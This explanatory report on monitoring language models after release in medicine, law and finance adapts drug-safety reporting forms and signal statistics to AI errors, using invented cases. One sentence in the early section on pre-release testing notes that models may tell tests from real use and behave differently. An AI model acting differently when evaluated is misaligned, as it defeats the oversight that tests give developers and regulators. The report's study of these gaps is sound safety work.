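# Post-market surveillance of language models in medicine, law and finance

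## What surveillance after release means for language models in licensed work

Post-market surveillance means collecting and analysing safety information about a product in use, and acting on it. Drug regulators have relied on it for decades because trials before sale involve a limited number of people under controlled conditions, and some harm appears only when the product is used more widely. An adverse event is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but that somebody caught, or that happened to have no effect.

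Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used in work that the law reserves for licensed people. Doctors use them to draft records and get second opinions, lawyers use them to research and write briefs, and financial advisers use them to write to clients. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) cites a figure of 66% of American physicians using them. Some of the resulting errors go uncaught. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that more than six in ten financial professionals believe flawed AI content has reached something their firm gave a client. Because that figure measures belief, the real number of errors could be higher or lower.

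### Why tests before release miss errors

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why developers' tests before release are not enough. The tests mostly run in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so it may fail a test it once passed. The model usually sits inside a larger product, with search tools and record systems that the standard tests do not cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. One cause it lists, peculiar to AI, is that models have become better at distinguishing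 a test from real use and may behave differently in the two.

Wu and colleagues measured a more ordinary cause, using a test of 100 cases based on primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Specialists then chose changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that should not have affected the right advice. Every model did worse on the changed cases. Real patient records are full of such irrelevant detail, so a score on cases without it probably overstates how well a model would do in practice.

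Testing a model alone also leaves out the person who uses it. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians cases, some with AI help and some without. The physicians wrote better treatment plans with the help, but they often left out the model's good suggestions. The patient receives the plan the doctor signs, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

Clinical research could fill some of the gap if it kept up. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The average time between a model's release and the publication of a study on it grew from about four months to about eighteen. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% studied a model family that its developer no longer updated,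 and half gave no version or date of access, so nobody can tell exactly which system they tested. The lag is partly due to which models researchers choose, since trials of current models were no further behind than other studies of current models. But a trial takes one to two years and new model families arrive every six to nine months, so even a trial of a well-chosen model will often report on one that hospitals have already replaced.

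### What a licence changes

Licensed work differs from most other uses of language models because a named person answers for the result. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and leaves them with the duty to check records that AI has written. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes a similar position on firms that use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) describes how financial regulation as a whole developed around a licensed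 adviser who owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity cover.

Professions are licensed because clients cannot easily check the work. A patient cannot tell whether a summary of her hospital stay is complete, and most litigants would not know how to look up a precedent. Client complaints are therefore a poor source of information about errors. But surveillance in these fields can build on existing regulators, which know who the practitioners are and can investigate and discipline them.

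Medical boards regulate physicians and have no authority over the tools they use, as the FSMB states. Holding a physician responsible also becomes harder as the tools do more on their own. FSMB (2026) has set up a workgroup to draft guidance for the boards, particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. The advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) that disciplinary review becomes much harder without audit trails and preserved logs. This applies to supervised tools as well, because a board needs to see what the software showed a doctor to judge whether she was careless.

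### Three invented cases

The three cases that follow are invented, but nothing in them is exotic.

A hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. One patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, but the draft leaves it out and the hospital doctor signs it. Three weeks later the family doctor, relying on the summary, prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The patient bears the harm, which could be a fatal allergic reaction. The hospital doctor could have noticed the omission within minutes by comparing the draft with the record. A pharmacist with a separate allergy list might notice at the counter, and so might the patient. Otherwise, the error stays hidden until the patient next needs an antibiotic, which may never happen. If the patient does have a reaction, the family doctor may well report it as a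 drug reaction without considering the software that drafted the summary.

If a lawyer files a brief that cites a nonexistent precedent, the client suffers when the argument fails, and the opposing side and the court waste time looking for the case. Either of them can discover the error this way, usually within days or weeks of the filing, and the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check.

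A financial adviser sends a client a letter, drafted by a language model, that gives a fund's annual charge as 0.5% when the fund charges 1.5%. On an investment of £100,000, the client pays about £1,000 a year more than she expected. She could notice the error by comparing the letter with her annual statement, and the firm's compliance staff could notice it if they happened to sample that letter, but either might take a year or more. If the model made the same error in letters to several hundred clients, the total loss would be serious, yet each complaint would look like a small misunderstanding. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some writers want every incident reported, however minor, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in aggregate.

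Errors in legal briefs come to light soonest because readers can check a brief easily and opposing counsel gains by finding a mistake. Publicly known language model errors will therefore overrepresent law relative to medicine and finance.

### Who can see what

Four parties are involved in each of these documents. The model developer trains the language model. The vendor sells a product built on it, and may be the same company. The deployer is the hospital, law firm, bank or other organisation that uses the product. The professional user is the licensed person who uses the output and is responsible for the work. Their views differ roughly as follows.

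| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own tests; changes to the model; some of the traffic | The final document; what happened to the client |
| Vendor | The product's instructions to the model; customers' complaints | How the developer trained the model; the harm, unless a customer mentions it |
| Deployer | Source records; final documents; complaints from clients | The inside of the model; the same error at other organisations |
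| Professional user | The draft, the source material and often the client | Whether colleagues elsewhere have met the same error |

Rao and colleagues, who held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers, found several obstacles to sharing information between developers and deployers. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it. Logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. Some staff use AI through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. If the lawyer in the invented case did that, the firm may have no record that a language model was involved.

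Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm, and the discharge summary example supports their conclusion. If the developer sees the draft at all, it sees a fluent document with no obvious errors. The hospital has both the draft and the allergy list and could compare them automatically, but it cannot tell whether forty other hospitals have the same problem.

### Types of error

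The invented examples involve different types of error, and who can find an error depends on its type. Fabrication, which many writers call hallucination, is output that states as fact something that does not exist, such as the precedent in the brief. Misstatement is a false claim about something real, such as the wrong charge for the fund. Omission is leaving out something that should be there, such as the allergy. A reader can expose a fabricated case by searching for it, and a misstated fee by checking the fund's own documents, but an omission gives the reader nothing to look up. Wu and colleagues observe that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks identical to a complete one.

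Omissions may also be the larger problem in medicine. Across the 20 general models and four clinical tools in Wu and colleagues' main analysis, the advice carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases.) *IatroBench* (2026), a separate test of clinical omissions, found a similar pattern. Its six models' average scores for omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while their average scores for harmful advice never exceeded 0.61. However, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer merely implied it. Both tests also concern medical advice, which is a different task from summarizing an existing record. Still, a surveillance system that checks only for invented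 facts would probably miss much of the harm.

Over-reliance is a user error in which someone accepts output without the scrutiny it needs. Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias. It played a part in all three invented cases, since somebody handled each document and could have checked it. Professional guidance may even encourage it. Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (2024) allows that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer has had good experience with it. A commentary in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong, and simple arithmetic supports the criticism. Suppose that one answer in fifty contains a false citation. A lawyer who has checked fifty answers still has a 36% chance of having seen none (0.98^50). One person's good experience is therefore weak evidence about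 uncommon but serious errors, which is a strong argument for pooling the experience of many.

### Four choices in any reporting system

Pooling requires a reporting system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that the designers of such a system must specify: which events people should report, what a report should contain, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The paper, which California's governor requested, covers the most capable AI models in general, and some of its advice applies differently to licensed work.

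Bommasani and colleagues recommend that reporting start with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have buried useful reports among irrelevant ones. But a narrow list may exclude near misses. If the hospital doctor spots the missing allergy and types it in, nobody is harmed, yet the hospital still learns what it needs to know about the product. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Legal and database definitions of an AI "incident" differ on whether near misses count.

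A useful report on the fee letter would include the product and model version, the adviser's instructions, the fund documents the model had, the draft, and the letter as sent. Much of that is confidential. Bommasani and colleagues mention one remedy from aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator.

Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers combined with voluntary ones from users. For licensed work this looks like the wrong way round, or at least incomplete, because the developer sees least of what happens to the client. A regulator could place the duty on deployers or professional users, over whom it already has power. But a duty alone will not produce the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. A doctor who reports the missing allergy also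 reveals that she signed without checking, so she needs some protection if she is to come forward. They also raise the possibility of exempting developers from some mandatory reporting in return for sufficient testing before release. Such tests miss a lot, so the exemption would cut off reports where they add most.

Bommasani and colleagues think reports should go to agencies with authority and expertise in the field concerned. For the discharge summary, that might mean the medical board, the medical device regulator or the hospital's own safety team. The vendor needs to know as well. Someone also has to pay staff to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the American system of mandatory cyber-incident reporting will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to exceed the cost.

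### Detect, report, analyse, act

A reporting channel is one part of surveillance, which runs in four steps.

Surveillance begins with detection. Someone may notice a problem without searching systematically and send in a spontaneous report. An organisation may also carry out active surveillance, a planned search for harm in records or samples, as when a hospital compares a thousand summaries with the allergy lists behind them. AI providers automatically filter their models' inputs and outputs, but these filters look mainly for harmful or forbidden content, so a letter with the wrong fee would pass. Automation also falls short in detecting faults in the services themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

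Reporting a problem gets the information to someone who can compare it with other reports. For a single event, analysts make a causality assessment, a structured judgement of how likely it is that the product caused the harm. If an allergy is missing from a summary, for example, the model may have dropped it, or nobody may have entered it in the record. Across many events, analysts look for a signal, a pattern that suggests a possible new risk and calls for investigation. To turn a signal into a rate, they need a denominator, the number of times the model was used. Without it, thirty missing allergies in ten thousand summaries (0.3%) would look the same as thirty in ten million (0.0003%).

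The last step is corrective action, which removes or reduces a known risk through measures such as a recall, a warning or a changed model version. Each party in the supply chain can take different actions. A developer can retrain the model, but if it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. A vendor can make its product copy the allergy list straight from the record, so that the list doesn't depend on the model's draft. The hospital can switch the product off. The medical board can discipline the doctor who signed the summary, but it has no authority over the tool, which will keep drafting summaries in the same way unless someone tells the vendor.

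## How drug safety systems collect reports

Drug regulators have been collecting reports of suspected harm since the 1960s. This work is called pharmacovigilance, and much of it depends on spontaneous reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients. A regulator of language models could copy most of the procedure. The report form would need more changes because, unlike a drug's packaging, a model's output usually doesn't identify the product.

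The invented discharge summary could lead to a drug report. Suppose the patient takes the amoxicillin, has a severe allergic reaction and spends two nights in hospital. The doctor who treats her suspects the antibiotic caused the reaction and decides to report it.

### From suspicion to database

The international standard for such reports, which the European Medicines Agency publishes as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the European Union in March 2026. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect medicine, and at least one adverse event or other relevant observation, such as a medication error. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, and the patient's age, sex or initials are enough to show this. A social media username is not enough, and neither is a statement that "twenty patients"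 had a reaction, until someone can tie the reaction to a particular patient. Requiring identifiable people helps analysts remove duplicates and go back to the reporter with questions.

The doctor can report the reaction without showing that amoxicillin caused it. Under the guideline, a spontaneous report implies a suspicion that the drug was the cause, even when the reporter gives no opinion on this. The rule is deliberate, since a doctor who sees one case can rarely be sure of the cause.

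A person reporting an adverse event can send the report to the regulator or to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer receives it, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives the company 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, an immediate threat to life, a hospital admission, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it. The international guideline counts the 15 days from the day that anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the minimum information for a report. If the company receives new medical details, it has another 15 days to send a follow-up report. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to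 keep records and report.

The amoxicillin reaction is serious but not unexpected, because the labelling already warns of severe allergic reactions, so the American 15-day deadline doesn't apply. For a drug that has been on sale for more than three years, the company can include the case in an annual report, due within 60 days of the anniversary of approval. The FDA might hear of it from the company about fourteen months after the event. Other countries may require companies to report serious expected reactions sooner.

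Staff then code the case. The FDA uses a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that "throat closed up" and "anaphylaxis" can be coded under related terms, and it structures the record in an international format called E2B. Since 1 October 2026, companies that use the FDA's electronic gateway have had to send reports in the newest version of that format. The record also includes a narrative, which the guideline describes as a stand-alone "medical story", with the patient's history, the course of the event and any evidence about its cause.

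Under the American rule, a company can also attach documents such as hospital discharge summaries. Here the attachment would be the faulty summary itself, which shows no allergy. A reviewer would reasonably conclude that nobody had known about the allergy and that the family doctor had been unlucky. The database would gain another report of a well-known reaction to a well-known drug, with no mention of the software that left the allergy out.

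### The Yellow Card

Britain's system, the Yellow Card scheme, grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Companies sold thalidomide as a sedative from the late 1950s, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide before the manufacturers withdrew it from the main European markets at the end of 1961. Individual doctors had seen affected babies, but Britain had no central office to combine their observations. The government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and the next year the committee sent doctors and dentists yellow cards for reporting suspected reactions.

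The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency now runs the scheme, mostly online. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and patients can report voluntarily, while drug companies are legally required to. The agency asks for every suspected reaction to a new medicine under additional monitoring, which has a black triangle on its leaflet, but mainly wants reports of serious reactions to established medicines. This is sensible because doctors have limited patience for reporting, and the same approach would suit language models. A hospital could ask staff to report every error in the first months after introducing a new tool or making a major model change, and only dangerous errors after that.

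### The FDA's new database

American doctors and patients also report voluntarily. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform intended to hold reports about everything the agency regulates. The FDA says it previously processed about six million reports a year in seven databases, which cost roughly $37 million a year to run. It expects the new system to save about $120 million over five years.

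At launch, AEMS replaced FAERS, the database for drugs, biological products and cosmetics, and two databases for animal drugs and animal food. AEMS also displays reports from VAERS, the vaccine database that the FDA manages jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the VAERS website and reporting requirements have not changed, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. The FDA lists VAERS among the replaced databases, which overstates the change. Drug and device companies' reporting duties also stayed the same, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

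The larger change is that the FDA now publishes drug reports daily instead of quarterly. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said in *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* that it was unclear how anyone would assess the credibility of reports published so quickly. Daily publication also doesn't shorten delays before a report reaches the FDA. If a manufacturer holds the amoxicillin case for its annual report, the public could still wait up to fourteen months to see it.

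The FDA planned to move medical device reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026, and it appears to have missed that date. In mid-June, FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* still described the old device database as live, with monthly updates. In late July, FDA's *MDR Data Files* still said that the device data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the device centre's list of updates, shows new coding instructions for device reports in August but no notice of a completed move up to 25 November. Some dates on that list are blank, so the FDA may have finished the move without announcing it, but there is no good evidence that it has. MAUDE is therefore still worth checking for reports about medical software.

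The FDA acknowledges that its public database contains many duplicates and that some reports lack necessary information. Nobody has confirmed what the reports claim, and a report does not establish that the product caused the event, which might have come from the patient's illness or another drug. The reports also cannot show how often an event occurs. The disclaimer that users must accept before searching, reproduced in Reed Smith's *FDA Launching Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System*, explains that people may not report events and that the database does not record how often people use each product. For the same reasons, it warns against using the data alone to compare products or to follow changes over time.

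Reed Smith's lawyers, who write from the defence side of drug and device litigation, welcome the disclaimer as material for cross-examining plaintiffs' experts. Morgan Lewis expects the easier searches to bring more questions from plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups. Language model vendors would have the same worry about a public database. American drug law partly addresses it by providing that a report is not an admission that the drug caused harm. The law also bars the FDA from releasing the names of patients, health professionals and hospitals in the reports. A similar rule for language models would give some protection to a doctor reporting a summary she had signed.

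### Reports that nobody sends

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. The usual reference is Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies had searched intensively for reactions, and the review calculated what share of those reactions had never entered a spontaneous reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For studies of specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

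Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably correct for under-reporting, because the range of estimated rates is too wide. A hundred reports would represent about 560 reactions if 82% go unreported, but 5,000 if 98% do. The review is also twenty years old, and online forms may have improved reporting since then, though the FDA still lists under-reporting as a limitation of its data.

Clinicians' reasons for not reporting drug reactions have changed less than the reporting forms. In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2009), Elena Lopez-Gonzalez, Maria Herdeiro and Adolfo Figueiras reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals do not report. The most common reason, found in 95% of the studies, was the mistaken belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Lack of time or interest appeared in 77%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion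 in 72%. In about two thirds of the studies, professionals thought that a single case could add nothing to medical knowledge, or felt unable to tell whether the drug was responsible. A 2023 update by Paula García-Abeijon and colleagues again found that the most common reasons were not knowing what to report and lack of time or interest.

All of these reasons apply to language models, some more strongly. A doctor can type in a missing allergy in five seconds, but filling in a form would take far longer. She may make a dozen such corrections a day, and each looks too trivial to mention. She also has more reason to doubt the cause, since she cannot see what the software did. A reporting system for language models could well miss an even larger share of errors unless reporting is easier than it is for drugs. The obvious remedy is a button beside the draft that sends the report and fills in the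 technical details automatically.

### A report form for language models

The drug form fits language models worst in its technical details. The American rule requires the drug's name, dose, frequency, route, lot number and dates of use, the diagnosis it was for, and any other medicines the patient was taking. The form also has fields for whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. Each field has a rough counterpart for a language model, but the professional using the model can fill in only some of them.

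| Drug report | Language model report | Can the professional user see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Name of the vendor's product | Usually, if she used it herself |
| Lot number | Version of the model, the system prompt and the filters | Rarely |
| Dose and route | User prompt and settings | Her own prompt, but seldom the settings |
| Other medicines taken | Documents the software retrieved for the model | Sometimes, as a list of sources |
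| Dates of use | Date and time of the output | Usually |
| Diagnosis for use | The task, such as drafting a summary | Yes |
| Whether the event stopped or returned | Whether the error recurs with the same inputs | Only if she can rerun them unchanged |

The system prompt is the vendor's standing instructions to the model, which the user normally doesn't see. Settings include the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Retrieved documents are texts that the software fetches from sources such as a patient's record or a legal database and passes to the model with the request.

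The lot number is the hardest field to replace, because a language model product can change overnight under the same name, whereas a drug's lot number stays the same from the factory to the pharmacy. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) asks for comments and sets no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such devices may change through their models, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails, and another company may update the model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect these outside updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. If manufacturers may struggle to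 detect an update, a hospital doctor is unlikely to know which version she used.

A doctor who reports a language model's error may not need to know the model version, system prompt, retrieved documents or settings behind it. With drugs, a doctor can copy the lot number from the box, and the manufacturer can look up how it made that lot. A language model vendor could similarly give every output a reference number and store those details under it. The doctor would report only the number and what went wrong, which would also keep most of the patient's record out of the report. This works only if the vendor still has its logs when someone discovers the error, which could take a year or more. American drug companies must keep their records of adverse events for ten years.

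With good logs, investigators could rerun a prompt on a test system without harming anyone, whereas giving a patient the suspect drug again can be dangerous. One rerun proves little, though, because the model's answers vary. If the model omits the allergy from 3% of drafts, there is a 54% chance that twenty reruns will all include it (0.97^20). A hundred reruns have about a 95% chance of showing the error at least once. The vendor also needs access to the old version of the model, which the developer may have retired.

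Two of the drug rules also need adjusting. The first is the minimum for a valid report, which includes an identifiable patient. That requirement makes sense when the event is a bodily reaction, but a false citation that a lawyer catches before filing has no victim. Where a country requires reports of medication errors caught before they reached a patient, the international guideline already allows the report to omit the patient. For language models, a reasonable minimum would be a specific output, a reporter who has seen it, the product's name, and a description of the error.

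The other difficulty is deciding which errors are "unexpected". Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. If that notice counted as labelling, a vendor could call every error expected and never face a short reporting deadline. The American drug rule prevents this by treating an event as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than the label's description. For example, a label that mentions only raised liver enzymes does not cover the death of liver tissue. By the same reasoning, a notice that a chatbot "may make mistakes" would not cover the omission of penicillin allergies from discharge summaries, and the vendor would have to report that error quickly.

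### Filling in the form for the discharge summary

The hospital doctor who signed the summary could name the product and the date. She probably typed no prompt, since many such tools need only a click and use the vendor's instructions as the prompt. She would leave the version, the settings and the retrieved documents blank.

The blank for retrieved documents matters most here because it shows whether the model received the allergy. The software may have passed the model the whole record, including the allergy list, and the model left the allergy out. Or the software may have passed along only the notes from the current stay, when the allergy was in an older entry. The draft would look the same either way, but the vendor would have to change the model or its instructions in the first case and fix the retrieval step in the second. The form should also include both the draft and the signed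 version, because the doctor might have deleted the allergy herself while shortening the text.

The family doctor learns of the harm but is worse placed to report it. She can name amoxicillin because she prescribed it, but she cannot name the drafting tool, or even know that one was used, unless the summary carries a label. Her report about the software would therefore lack a suspect product and fail the minimum test, which her report about the drug would pass. A line at the foot of the summary with the product's name and a reference number would let her report both.

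## How patterns and causes are found in reports

Analysts at drug regulators use reports in two ways. They compare counts across the whole database to find products with unusually many reports of one problem, and they study individual reports to judge whether the product caused the harm. The counting methods would work on language model reports almost unchanged, but they would have the same faults. The methods for judging cause need more adaptation, but investigators can run experiments on a language model that they couldn't run on a patient.

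### Comparing shares of reports

The standard way to compare counts is disproportionality analysis. For example, a hypothetical database might hold 5,000 reports about clinical assistants, which are language model products for doctors. Assistant A accounts for 200 of them, 20 of which concern invented doses. The other 4,800 cover all other assistants, and 100 of those concern invented doses.

| | Invented dose | Any other error | Total |
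|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 (a) | 180 (b) | 200 |
| All other assistants | 100 (c) | 4,700 (d) | 4,800 |
| Total | 120 | 4,880 | 5,000 |

Invented doses make up 10% of the reports on A and about 2.1% of the reports on the rest. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, or [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = 4.8. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds are 20 to 180 for A and 100 to 4,700 for the rest, so the ratio is ad/bc, about 5.2. For either measure, a value of 1 would mean that invented doses make up the same share of the reports on A as of the reports on the rest.

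Chance could produce a high ratio, so analysts add a confidence interval. They work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, whose standard error is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), here about 0.26. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 8.6. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smallest cell, the 20 reports of invented doses on A.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) set thresholds that analysts still use: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the product and the problem were unrelated. Assistant A easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 48.

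Evans and colleagues tried the thresholds on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain's Yellow Card database and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed more investigation. The thresholds are therefore best used to decide which reports people should read first.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statistical flag from a signal of suspected causality, which must also be new and clinically credible. Reviewers check whether the product's labelling already lists the problem and read the narratives to see whether the cases resemble each other. The US FDA publishes a quarterly list of drugs under evaluation, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*,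 but a listing does not mean that the agency has found a risk. After evaluating a signal, the agency may take no action, require a label change or suspend marketing.

### Small counts

Suppose assistant B has only two reports in the same database, and one of them concerns an invented dose. If product and error were unrelated, B would have 2 × 120/5,000 = 0.048 such reports. The one observed report is about 21 times the expected number, so a single doctor's report makes B look far worse than A.

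Bayesian methods deal with this by assuming at first that product and error are unrelated, and moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* sets out a common version, which adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. B's ratio then falls from 21 to 1.5/0.548, or 2.7, while A's falls only from 20/4.8 = 4.2 to 20.5/5.3 = 3.9. Analysts usually report the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, called the information component, and flag a combination when the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero, which is true of A but not of B.

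Shrinkage reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults in products with few users. For errors that could kill someone, a regulator should read every report rather than wait for the ratio to reach a threshold.

### Publicity

Suppose a newspaper then runs a story about a patient who nearly died from a dose that A invented. Doctors who had been correcting such doses without telling anyone start to report them, and 40 more reports arrive. Invented doses now account for 60 of A's 240 reports, or 25%, and the PRR rises from 4.8 to 12, even though A invents doses at the same rate as before.

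The odds ratio also rises, to about 15.7, with a confidence interval of 11.0 to 22.3. The old estimate of 5.2 is far outside that interval because confidence intervals account for chance but not for changes in who reports. The 40 new reports may all be accurate, but they distort the comparison because doctors who use other assistants haven't become any more likely to report.

Lawsuits can distort the figures much more than this. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 20.7 million FDA reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of mass litigation in the United States, had an odds ratio of 157.9. Lawyers filed 84.5% of its cases. When Qi and colleagues counted only reports from health professionals, the ratio fell to 6.33. Canadian data gave 6.24,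 though from only three cases, and Japanese data gave 10.5 from 18 cases.

A database of language model errors would need the same protection. It should record whether each report came from a professional user, a client or a lawyer, so that analysts can recalculate the ratios for each group. Cutroneo and colleagues also suggest following the ratio over time. If A's ratio jumps in the week of the newspaper story and the software hasn't changed, publicity is the more likely explanation. If the vendor updated the model that week, analysts would have to investigate both the publicity and the update.

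### Masking, duplicates and shared faults

Extra reports about one product can also hide a problem in another, which analysts call masking. Suppose assistant C accounts for 400 of the original reports, of which 20 (5%) concern invented doses. Before the newspaper story, C's PRR is 2.3 and it passes the thresholds. The 40 new reports on A raise the background rate to which C is compared, so C's PRR drops to 1.7, below the threshold of 2. C would still just pass a looser rule from a study by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which required three reports and an interval entirely above 1. If analysts leave A out of the calculation, C's PRR rises to 2.75.

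Qi and colleagues found heavy masking in real data when they examined 34 common drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis. The drugs' odds ratios should have been near 1, but the median was 0.16 because so many of the osteonecrosis reports concerned a few other drugs. Removing reports on the three dominant groups of drugs raised the median to 0.44. This case may be extreme, since *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites the general finding that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. But a new database of language model errors would be small, and a few popular products would probably dominate it.

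Duplicates inflate ratios more directly. A pharmacist, a hospital and a vendor might each report the same invented dose. Qi and colleagues removed 4.1 million duplicate rows from 24.8 million and still found records that looked like the same case under different numbers. If five of A's original 20 reports were duplicates, its true PRR would be 3.7. A reference number on every output would make most duplicates easy to find.

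Reports are harder to analyze when one code covers problems with different causes. The medical dictionary that the FDA uses has no separate preferred term for avascular necrosis, which is bone death that mostly affects the hip. Doctors' reports of it therefore share a code with bone death in the jaw, which has different causes. Qi and colleagues had to remove about 9,800 of roughly 34,000 possible cases to separate the two. A dictionary for language model errors would need separate codes for an invented dose, a misread dose and a missing dose, since vendors would correct each differently.

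Many vendors build their products on the same few language models, so one update can cause the same fault in many products, which rarely happens with drugs. If an update causes every assistant to invent doses more often, the share of reports about invented doses rises for both A and the comparison group, and every PRR stays close to 1. To detect the fault, analysts would have to group reports by underlying model as well as by product, and compare each month with earlier months. They could do this only if the reports recorded which model was running.

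### Why these ratios are not risks

The PRR is calculated only from reports, which omit unreported errors and do not show how often each assistant was used. A PRR of 4.8 therefore does not mean that A is 4.8 times as likely as other assistants to invent a dose.

A ratio can even rise because a product has become safer. Suppose that A's vendor fixes most of its other faults, and the reports about them fall from 180 to 60. Invented doses now account for 20 of 80 reports, or 25%, and the PRR is 12, the same as after the newspaper story, when doctors reported more.

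The number of errors reported for an assistant also depends on the kind of work it does. If A is used mainly on cancer wards, it handles more complicated doses than an assistant in a general practice, so more errors would not be surprising. Drug surveillance has a similar problem, called confounding by indication, in which the illness that led to the prescription causes the event. Analysts can limit the comparison to other assistants used on cancer wards, but if all of those invent doses too, the signal disappears. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using restricted comparisons as a check. They also warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence of safety. Measuring how often A invents doses requires checking a sample of its output.

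### Judging a single case

Causality assessment concerns one report at a time. The WHO-UMC system, from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala, has six categories.

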